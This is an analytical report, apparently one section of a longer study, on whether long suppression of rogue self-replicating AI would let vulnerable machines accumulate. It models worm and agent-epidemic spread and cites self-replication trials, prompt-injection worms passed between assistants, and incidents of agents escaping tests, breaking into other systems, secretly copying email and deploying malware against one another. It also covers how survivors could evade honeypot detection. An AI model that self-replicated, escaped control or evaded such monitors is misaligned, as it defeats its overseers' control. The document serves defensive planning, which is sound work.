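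Palisade also published a simulator that, according to the website Demystify, projects 13,000 copies of a capable model in twelve hours, as an upper bound that assumes unlimited vulnerable targets and no defence. Simple compounding gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81 percent of attempts succeed, the number of copies multiplies by 1.81 each round and reaches 1.81^16, or about 13,300, after 16 rounds, which take twelve hours.

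The total depends heavily on the success rate. At 33 percent, the same calculation gives 96 copies, and at 6 percent it gives two or three. The 81 percent rate also doesn't apply to most of the copies, because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen models, which succeed only 19 percent of the time. One Opus 4.6 agent and its Qwen descendants would together produce about 65 copies in twelve hours.

The Toronto runs don't give a good estimate of the doubling time because five doublings would fill the 33-machine network. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations in seven days, so successive copies in that chain were at most about 33 hours apart on average.

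Copying would be much slower on cheap household devices. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether AI models could replicate without a data centre. Its researchers linked 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, to run a model too large for any one of them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Anthropic estimates that at such speeds a small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours.

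If copies doubled every 28 to 51 hours without any failures, they would need 16 to 29 days to reach 13,000. A week after suppression ended, one surviving copy on such devices would have become between 10 and 64 copies, and defenders might still find them all. On well-equipped servers with plenty of targets, defenders who waited a week would be far too late.

### Machines that can host a copy

Most computers can't run the models in the Palisade trials. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs, the processors that run large models, while Qwen3.6-27B needs only one. Air and colleagues gave the attacking model the address of its target. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable servers with both a suitable GPU and an exploitable weakness.

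Guan and colleagues partly avoided this obstacle by letting copies share a model. Only five of their 33 machines counted as having a GPU. A copy on any other machine could still attack its neighbours, but it had to send its queries to a model running elsewhere. Such a worm can therefore spread to many more machines than can run the model, but copies on machines without GPUs can do little if defenders cut them off from every GPU. This could not happen in the main runs, because a shared bank of GPUs outside the test network handled all the queries. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

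In tests described in Anthropic's report, a model that could carry out a replication sequence was far too large to run on the target devices. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, completed the sequence on all eight test nodes in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The nodes were simulated Android devices with an interface deliberately left open, so the task required almost no hacking. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each node. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, even when it could ask a larger model for help.

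Small models did better at single steps. Qwen3.5-9B set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the report, says the model's success rate at this step rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when each generation passed notes to the next. If that also happened outside the laboratory, success per attempt would rise during an outbreak, whereas the epidemic models in earlier sections hold it constant.

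Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough for the whole sequence by the end of 2026. The projection extends a trend in general capability scores, and the speed of cheap devices would still limit such a model. Anthropic also considered a network of two million infected devices, about the size of a real one called Kimwolf. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. A count of infected devices would therefore greatly overstate the computing power a rogue AI had obtained.

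### How quickly copies would disappear

None of these tests measured how quickly copies would be lost, because nobody tried to remove them. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion. As a rough guide, a copy that lasts 10 days and makes an attempt every 45 minutes makes 320 attempts. Even at a 6 percent success rate, it would produce about 19 successors if every attempt reached a suitable machine. R0 would then stay above 1 as long as more than one attempt in 19 reached such a machine. Detection alone would probably be too slow to stop the spread, and the outcome would depend mostly on how rare suitable machines were.

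The 10-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, and an AI worm might be easier to notice. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Anthropic's report, as described in TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, also says that a worm is harder to hide the faster it copies itself. But large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks on AI assistants, refers to an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and operated undetected for days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

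In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading models were good at obtaining computers but struggled to copy themselves onto them and to keep their access. The Palisade results suggest that copying has since become much easier, at least on undefended servers. Models' ability to keep access for weeks remains largely untested.

On household devices, losses could prevent an outbreak. A copy that needs 28 hours to produce a successor must last longer than that on average, or R0 is below 1. A model divided among 15 boxes is more fragile. If each box stays available for an average of 30 days, one of the 15 drops out every two days on average, but setting up the next copy takes three to six days. A worm could replace lost boxes from a reserve, but each copy would then need more devices.

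### Spread between AI assistants

An attack can also spread among AI assistants that are already running, without copying any model. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants that can message one another. An infected assistant persuades another to add the attacker's instructions to its permanent settings, and those instructions make it pass the attack on. The attack completed this cycle in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 to 84 percent, depending on the language model behind the assistant.

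Zhang and colleagues put these success rates into an SIS model of 40,000 assistants. They assumed that each assistant contacts five others in every cycle of interaction and that owners clean 5 percent of infected assistants per cycle. With a success rate of a, the reproduction number is

R0 = ln(1 + 5a) ÷ [−ln(1 − 0.05)],

where the logarithms convert figures per cycle into continuous rates. This gives an R0 of 21 to 32 and an endemic level of 95 to 97 percent. Only a comes from the trials. If owners clean half of the infected assistants in each cycle, R0 falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the endemic level to between 37 and 58 percent. Even the conversion makes a difference. Multiplying the 5a new infections per cycle by the 20 cycles that an average infection lasts would give an R0 of 40 to 84.

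A cleaned assistant with the same settings can catch the attack again, so it is reasonable to use an SIS model here, which rules out an overshoot in the number infected. Owners could make an assistant immune by switching on a sandbox, which keeps the assistant's changes out of its permanent settings and reduced the attack's success to zero. But none of the 50 saved or active configurations that Zhang and colleagues collected from real users had the sandbox switched on. If visible attacks would persuade owners to use it, years without attacks could leave more assistants vulnerable, as with the administrators who patched only when Slapper appeared.

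In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack spreads between AI assistants only through the documents they read and write for their users. A document written by an infected assistant can infect the assistant of whoever opens it next. The attack relied on an outside server to restore its text in each new document. For the largest tests, the researchers simulated three groups of 30 users and their assistants, and ran each group once with each of four language models. Assistants infected by time step 15 infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in steps 16 to 30 averaged 0.41 to 0.94.

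The formula for Rt predicts this decline as uninfected assistants run out, but two other things exaggerated it. Assistants infected later had less time to infect others before the run ended, and those whose documents had the most readers tended to be infected early. The estimates are also imprecise, since each model had only three runs and between 19 and 30 early infections. The assistants showed no sign of forgetting the attacker's instructions, and by the end the attack had reached 60 to 100 percent of them, so an Rt below 1 did not mean that they had become immune or that control was working.

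The infected documents are more relevant to suppression. One chain of infection stalled for 23 time steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. In another run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. If defenders cleaned every assistant but missed the documents, the attack could return from them. Such a return might often fail at first, because 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody and the most infectious 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions.

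### Testing suppression and release

In all of these tests, people designed the attack or told the model to spread. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to spread in its evaluations. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a partial exception. Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting versions of a programming task without telling them about one another. The agents concluded that the others were deliberately blocking them, and agents used self-replicating malware against each other. An outbreak's growth rate doesn't depend on who started it, but if models sometimes start to spread unprompted, new outbreaks could begin even after defenders had removed every earlier copy.

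Nobody in these studies suppressed a spreading AI and then lifted the suppression, so the results are evidence about how fast a rebound would grow, but not about whether it would overshoot the earlier level. The test networks could not have developed an immunity gap, because no vulnerable machines joined during a run and no owners patched any. In the worm model, this means A and p were both zero.

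To test for a gap, researchers would need two matching networks in which vulnerable machines keep arriving and owners keep patching or replacing them. They would block the worm in one network for the equivalent of several years, let it circulate in the other, and count the vulnerable machines in both before lifting the block. According to the worm model, the blocked network should contain more vulnerable machines only if attacks make owners patch faster. The result would therefore depend almost entirely on how strongly the simulated owners reacted to attacks, which researchers would have to base on how real owners behave.

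## Models and measurements: would vulnerable compute accumulate?

By the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly reported a rogue AI population that persisted outside human control, so any answer about whether vulnerable compute would accumulate under suppression is an inference. AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classes full escape as hypothetical. In one of the latest events covered by Hindustan Times' late-November review, *‘Significant loss of control’*, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the evidence points to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation as the causes of failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal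 Aviation Administration, which had set off speculation about a superintelligent attacker.

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, describes a scenario with about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, in which governments shut down the most harmful copies but cannot remove the rest without closing most data centres. No population of that size has come to light, though a small one might go unnoticed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three break-ins by its models. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and it then widened the search to about 481 million. Since a company can overlook a break-in in its own records, there are probably more cases than are publicly known.

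Some experts recommend preparing for long suppression. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns of "sovereign agents" that obtain computing resources, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. He wants the United States to prepare for prevention to fail, Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* reports. He also mentions Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could pay its own expenses and reproduce. Anthropic researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* advise preparing for a world where replicating AIs "are here to stay".

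### A model of the vulnerable pool

The worm model's equation for vulnerable machines is enough to work out when they would accumulate. If b machines join the pool of V each month, routine patching and retirement remove a fraction p of it, and patching prompted by visible attacks removes a further fraction a, then

dV/dt = b − (p + a)V.

The fraction *a* includes owners who fix the flaw after an attack on their own machine and owners who act on news of an attack. Suppressing rogue AI can enlarge the pool of vulnerable computers only by reducing *a*.

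If attacks become so rare that a falls to zero, the pool rises from b/(p + a) towards b/p, which is larger by a factor of 1 + a/p, using the earlier value of a. The table uses invented rates, with 100,000 machines joining the pool every month.

| Routine removal per month (p) | Attack-prompted removal per month (a) | Pool under visible attack | Limit once attacks are rare | Time to nine-tenths of the rise |
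|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 667,000 | 1,000,000 | 23 months |
| 10% | 1% | 909,000 | 1,000,000 | 23 months |
| 20% | 5% | 400,000 | 500,000 | 12 months |
| 4% | 5% | 1,110,000 | 2,500,000 | 58 months |

In the first row, the pool reaches about 900,000 after one year of suppression and 970,000 after two, so a third year makes little difference. A human population with a 60-year lifespan would take 138 years to complete nine-tenths of its rise. The routine removal rate in the last row is close to the rate at which Conficker infections disappeared, and a pool of similarly neglected machines could more than double.

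The pool may also grow for reasons unrelated to suppression. Suppose the inflow in the first row increases by 3 percent a month. After five years the pool is 3.3 million if attacks stay visible throughout, and 4.5 million if suppression removes attack-prompted patching. In the second case, the pool is nearly seven times as large as it was before suppression, but two-thirds of the increase would have happened anyway. Growth also reduces the relative effect of suppression, from 50 percent to 39 percent, because a growing pool has a larger share of newly added machines, which would not yet have been patched in response to attacks even without suppression.

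A moderately larger pool can support a much larger outbreak. In the worm model, the number of infected machines settles at V minus the threshold, and the threshold hardly depends on a if restarts remove copies much faster than patches do. If the threshold is 500,000 machines, then in the first row 167,000 machines are infected before suppression and up to 500,000, or three times as many, after a long suppression ends. With a threshold of 100,000, the number rises only from 567,000 to 900,000. The relative overshoot is therefore largest for a threat that could barely sustain itself before suppression.

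The excess of vulnerable machines would not last, because renewed attacks prompt owners to patch again, and half of the excess machines leave the pool in under five months. Total infection over the whole period would usually still be lower than without suppression. With the higher threshold, two years of suppression avert about 4 million machine-months of infection, and the rebound adds back about 2 million. Even if infection returns at once, the total is higher than without suppression only when suppression has lasted less than about six months.

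### The case for accumulation

Accumulation is most plausible among machines that no update will fix. Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, requires no password by default. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects other programs to AI services, requires one only if an administrator turns that setting on. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), attackers can therefore take over such a server through an open connection, without needing a software flaw. A server leaves the pool when its owner closes that connection or shuts the server down. If owners seldom do so until something goes wrong, p is small compared with a, and years without attacks could enlarge the pool several times over.

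Companies might also spend less on monitoring after a long quiet period. Each copy would then survive longer, so Rt could rise even if the number of vulnerable machines stayed the same. Monitoring has gaps even when the danger is well known. For example, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The inflow of vulnerable machines is probably increasing too. Google's security analysts found that published software flaws and exploits (programs that use them) nearly doubled between January and August 2026, growing roughly 10 percent a month. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers used 22 previously unknown flaws in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. These figures count flaws and exploits, not vulnerable machines. The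 number of machines affected by a flaw ranges from very few to a great many, as with two critical flaws announced that autumn in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites.

Smaller AI models could enlarge the pool of vulnerable computers without any new flaw, because more machines would have enough memory and processing power to host a copy. In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think this could soon add cheap household devices to the pool. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their tests did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

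Suppression would not slow this kind of growth, because developers would keep releasing smaller and more capable models. A rogue AI that returned after five years might infect far more machines than its predecessor, including many whose owners had been as careful as before. An immunity gap would not be the cause of this overshoot.

### Counting exposed AI servers

In early 2026, the security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the public in 130 countries. About half could carry out actions as well as produce text. Sysdig, another security company, mentions a Cisco survey that supports the figure. These servers matter more than their number suggests because copies of an AI worm on ordinary computers need a model running elsewhere, as they did in the Toronto tests. But many of the servers may run models too weak for this.

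Researchers would need more than one count to tell whether the pool is growing, and they would have to follow individual servers to learn why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a survey finds 175,000 open servers, and a month later 150,000 of them are still open and 30,000 new ones have appeared. About 14 percent have left the pool, and at these rates it would level off at 210,000. If attacks then became rare and the share leaving each month fell to 10 percent, with arrivals unchanged, the pool would approach 300,000. That fall in the departure rate, unlike a rise in arrivals, would be evidence that suppression had an effect.

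The surveys would have to use the same method each time and identify a server even after its address changed. Otherwise they would count it as one departure and one arrival, a problem that also affected the Code Red records. They should also cover other AI software, such as Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, because owners may switch programs, which would shrink one part of the pool and enlarge another.

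Attackers have found these servers. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI services between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Infobae cites another monitoring firm, GreyNoise, which recorded 91,403 sessions from October to January. If attacks quickly led owners to close their servers, we might expect fewer than 175,000 to be open. The number still open is weak evidence that a is small, since new servers arriving very quickly could also keep the pool large.

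Whether an owner responds to an attack probably depends on whether they notice it. In several cases of stolen access to paid AI services, Google's incident-response team found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. A customer with such a bill will close the account or change the password. Someone whose own server does extra work at night may notice nothing and leave it vulnerable. Suppression would make little difference to how many of these servers stay vulnerable, because attacks on them weren't leading to repairs.

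### Human attackers and the same machines

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Attackers mistook it for a real model and sent it the complete instructions for an attack program. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the program looks for AI models that anyone can reach and uses them to plan attacks on other machines, while the models' owners pay for the computing. The program had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Its instructions were to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. A day later, the honeypot received a second request with a script for installing such software, apparently on servers that handle video from smart cameras.

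People set up and directed this campaign, so it was not rogue AI, but it does show that attackers already want the machines a rogue AI would need. The program could also partly sustain itself by searching for more stolen keys and open services as it ran. Symantec, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described each break-in as "capable of funding the next".

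How far the campaign spread is unknown. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most of these were searches for open services or configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys. Symantec did not say how many attackers were behind them or how many victims the program had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, so Symantec could see what the program was supposed to do but not how well it worked. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers had no evidence that the program had been used in large-scale attacks.

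But Symantec's discovery was one of several. Between March and May 2026, three separate operators used Zenity Labs' decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers as the AI model behind their hacking tools. From October to mid-November, Amazon's decoys caught AI agents searching for keys to paid AI services. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says the agents extracted keys, tested them and stored the working ones for later use, though Amazon could not verify every result in the agents' records.

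These human-run attacks weaken the argument for accumulation. As long as criminals attack vulnerable machines, owners have a reason to secure them, even if defenders suppress rogue AI completely. If criminals account for four of the five percentage points of attack-prompted removal in the table's first row, suppressing rogue AI lowers the removal rate by only one point. The pool then grows by 7 percent, from 667,000 to 714,000, instead of by 50 percent.

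A larger rise would require a method of suppression that also stopped human attackers, such as years of blocking by internet providers. Hunting down rogue copies one at a time does not stop criminals from attacking vulnerable computers. It may even increase their attacks, because attackers compete for machines, as the operators of Mirai did. One server that Google's analysts examined held scripts for removing other intruders' back doors.

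### Repair, replacement and reinfection

Routine patching and the replacement of old machines limit the accumulation of vulnerable computers even without attackers. AI could speed up both finding and fixing flaws. The security firm Calif found one critical PHP flaw with the help of an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. According to *Part 2* in andmagazine, three US agencies told organizations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Such warnings could keep owners patching during a long period without visible attacks, as long as the agencies kept issuing them and people still took them seriously.

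AI also speeds up attacks on unpatched machines. Google's analysts found a system that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, then writes and runs an exploit without human involvement. Attackers exploited a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, according to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*. At the invented routine rate of 10 percent a month, fewer than 2 percent of owners would have installed a patch by then. Finding and fixing flaws faster therefore reduces the pool of vulnerable machines only if owners also install the fixes faster. Automatic updates can speed up installation for some software. Hundreds of useless AI-generated exploits also appeared after the PHP patches, and security researchers had to spend time checking each one.

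Reinfection is a further reason to doubt that suppression would leave a large excess of vulnerable machines. The instructions that Symantec captured had the program infect the same systems repeatedly, which makes sense only if owners often remove an infection without fixing the weakness that allowed it. Those machines stay vulnerable even after being infected, so preventing their infection would not add to the number of vulnerable machines.

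The same may apply to AI agents that adopt bad behaviour from one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes such spread as an epidemic in which one agent starts an unsafe strategy, others copy it, and some later correct themselves, though they do not necessarily become immune. The researchers tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. Agents took forbidden actions in 0 to 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent of cases when they had to continue from a record of unsafe work already in progress. Agents that rarely misbehave may therefore still be highly susceptible, and a low rate of incidents during suppression is weak evidence of how they would behave in an outbreak. The tests did not include an outbreak spreading between agents on its own.

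Suppression alone would probably cause a modest excess of vulnerable machines in most of the pool, and the excess would probably stop growing within a few years. Exposed AI servers and neglected devices could be exceptions if visible attacks currently persuade many of their owners to act, but nobody has measured whether attacks have this effect. Increasing numbers of machines and better AI models seem likely to enlarge the pool more than suppression would.

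### A critical number of agents

A few surviving copies might not be able to exploit a large pool of vulnerable computers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that AI agents that help one another may need a minimum number before their population can grow. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect. An animal population with this effect shrinks when it is below a critical size.

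In their model, a population has N active AI systems, each able to help add more. An addition may be a new copy on a stolen machine or an existing agent that joins the group. First suppose that every system works alone. In each round it succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ systems on average. A fraction μ of the population is lost per round, for example because defenders shut systems down. The change in each round is then N(κq − μ), so the population grows only if

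q > μ/κ.

The required chance of success is the loss rate divided by the additions per success. It does not depend on the population size, N, because doubling N doubles both additions and losses. On average, a single survivor therefore grows at the same proportional rate as a population of a thousand.

Now suppose that all N systems work together on one attempt and that a success adds κN systems. Growth requires the group's chance of success, q(N), to exceed μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. Searching more deeply resolves a constant share of the remaining failures per step, but each step multiplies the work needed. If the amount of useful work is proportional to N, then

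q(N) = 1 − (1 − q₀)(N/N₀)^(−c),

where q₀ is the measured chance of success for a group of size N₀, and c is the gain from collaboration. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−c). Setting q(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − q₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/c).

In the worked example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, growth requires a 20 percent success rate, and c is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that any number of agents was safe. The table keeps the same values for the group of 16 but varies μ/κ, which falls when defenders remove fewer copies.

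| Losses ÷ additions per success (μ/κ) | Critical number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 2,900 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.008 | 1 |

Weaker suppression therefore sharply reduces the number of survivors needed for growth. When losses fall by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, this critical number falls from 463 to 82. A group of 100 survivors that had been dying out would start to grow, even though none of its members had become more capable.

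A larger pool of vulnerable machines would have a similar effect if each success then led to more new copies. Suppose the pool grows by half, as in the first invented example of accumulation, and κ rises in proportion. Then μ/κ falls from 0.20 to 0.133, and the critical number falls from 463 to 47. Even a modest excess of vulnerable machines could therefore determine whether a rebound starts.

The model is also encouraging in one respect, because survivors that are too few to grow die out if losses stay high, even if defenders don't find every copy. In the example, a lone survivor succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so it could grow only if losses fell to about one twenty-fourth of their level. To last through decades of suppression, a population would need some other way to survive. Copies might lie dormant on machines that nobody checks, criminals might keep releasing new ones, or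 agents might keep escaping from tests.

How much this applies to real agents depends on c, for which there is little evidence. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark that asks for a working exploit. The fitted values of c range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the example's other values unchanged, the critical number would be between 88 and about 1,800. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and many other curves would pass through the same points. Building an exploit is also only one step towards adding a copy. Companies already run groups far larger than 16. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI deployed about 10,000 on a single mathematical problem.

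Collaboration may also stop helping once the population passes a certain size. If all agents depend on one channel whose useful output levels off at a scale of about 1,500 agents, the critical number in the example rises to about 550. If the gain from collaboration is slightly smaller, below about 0.026, no population of any size would grow. If crowding reduces the group's useful work, the population grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range. Defenders who prevent copies from communicating could therefore raise the critical number or make growth impossible.

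Crawley and Tanaka assume that targets never run short, so a population above the critical size grows without limit in their model. In reality, κ would fall as the population took over more of the vulnerable machines. They also hold the loss rate constant, although a larger population might attract more attention and lose a greater share of its members. Their model can help estimate whether a rebound would begin, but the height of the rebound's peak would depend on the number of vulnerable machines.

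### What to measure before easing off

Before relaxing suppression, defenders would need to count vulnerable machines repeatedly and sort them by what each could do for a rogue AI. A server with a suitable GPU can host a capable model, while a camera might only relay traffic. Defenders would have to track individual machines to distinguish those entering the vulnerable population from those leaving it. They would also have to count machines behind temporary blocks, which an ordinary external survey would miss.

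An experiment could estimate how much patching depends on a sense of danger. Researchers would warn a random half of the owners of exposed servers and compare how quickly the two groups patched them. If warnings worked well, defenders could use them to prompt the patching that visible attacks once prompted. If the warned owners did nothing, that would suggest that news of danger rarely leads owners to patch, and so the number of exposed servers would have risen little during suppression. Owners might still patch after attacks on their own machines, which this experiment would not test.

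Defenders would also have to test the best freely available models against isolated copies of a representative sample of these machines, so that nothing could spread. The results would go out of date quickly, given how fast success rates rose in the Palisade trials. The tests should use different numbers of agents, because a result for one or sixteen might not hold for a thousand. To measure losses, defenders could place harmless test programs on consenting companies' networks and record how long each one lasted before somebody removed it. They could then estimate Rt on release by multiplying attempts per day, the average lifetime in days, the share of attempts that reach a suitable machine, and the chance of success. If the estimate were above 1, they would have to patch at least a share 1 − 1/Rt of the vulnerable machines first.

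Defenders would also need to know how many rogue copies had survived, and honeypots can help with this. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server that distinguishes AI agents from other attackers by planting instructions that a language model might follow and by timing the replies. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which only 8 seemed to come from AI agents. That was an early result, and the campaigns of 2026 suggest that such agents are now much more common. Defenders would therefore also have to distinguish rogue copies from the many agents that criminals operate.

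A surviving copy can go undetected for months if defenders run too few decoys. Suppose there are 1,000 decoys among a million vulnerable machines, and one surviving copy attacks a random machine every 45 minutes. At 32 attempts a day, it would take about a month on average to hit a decoy, and it would have a 6 percent chance of avoiding them all for 90 days. If the pool of vulnerable machines had grown by half, that chance would rise to about 15 percent with the same number of decoys. Decoys would not detect a copy that stayed dormant. Defenders would therefore have to keep the decoys running after they began to lift controls, and lift them in stages, with enough time between stages for a new outbreak to show up.
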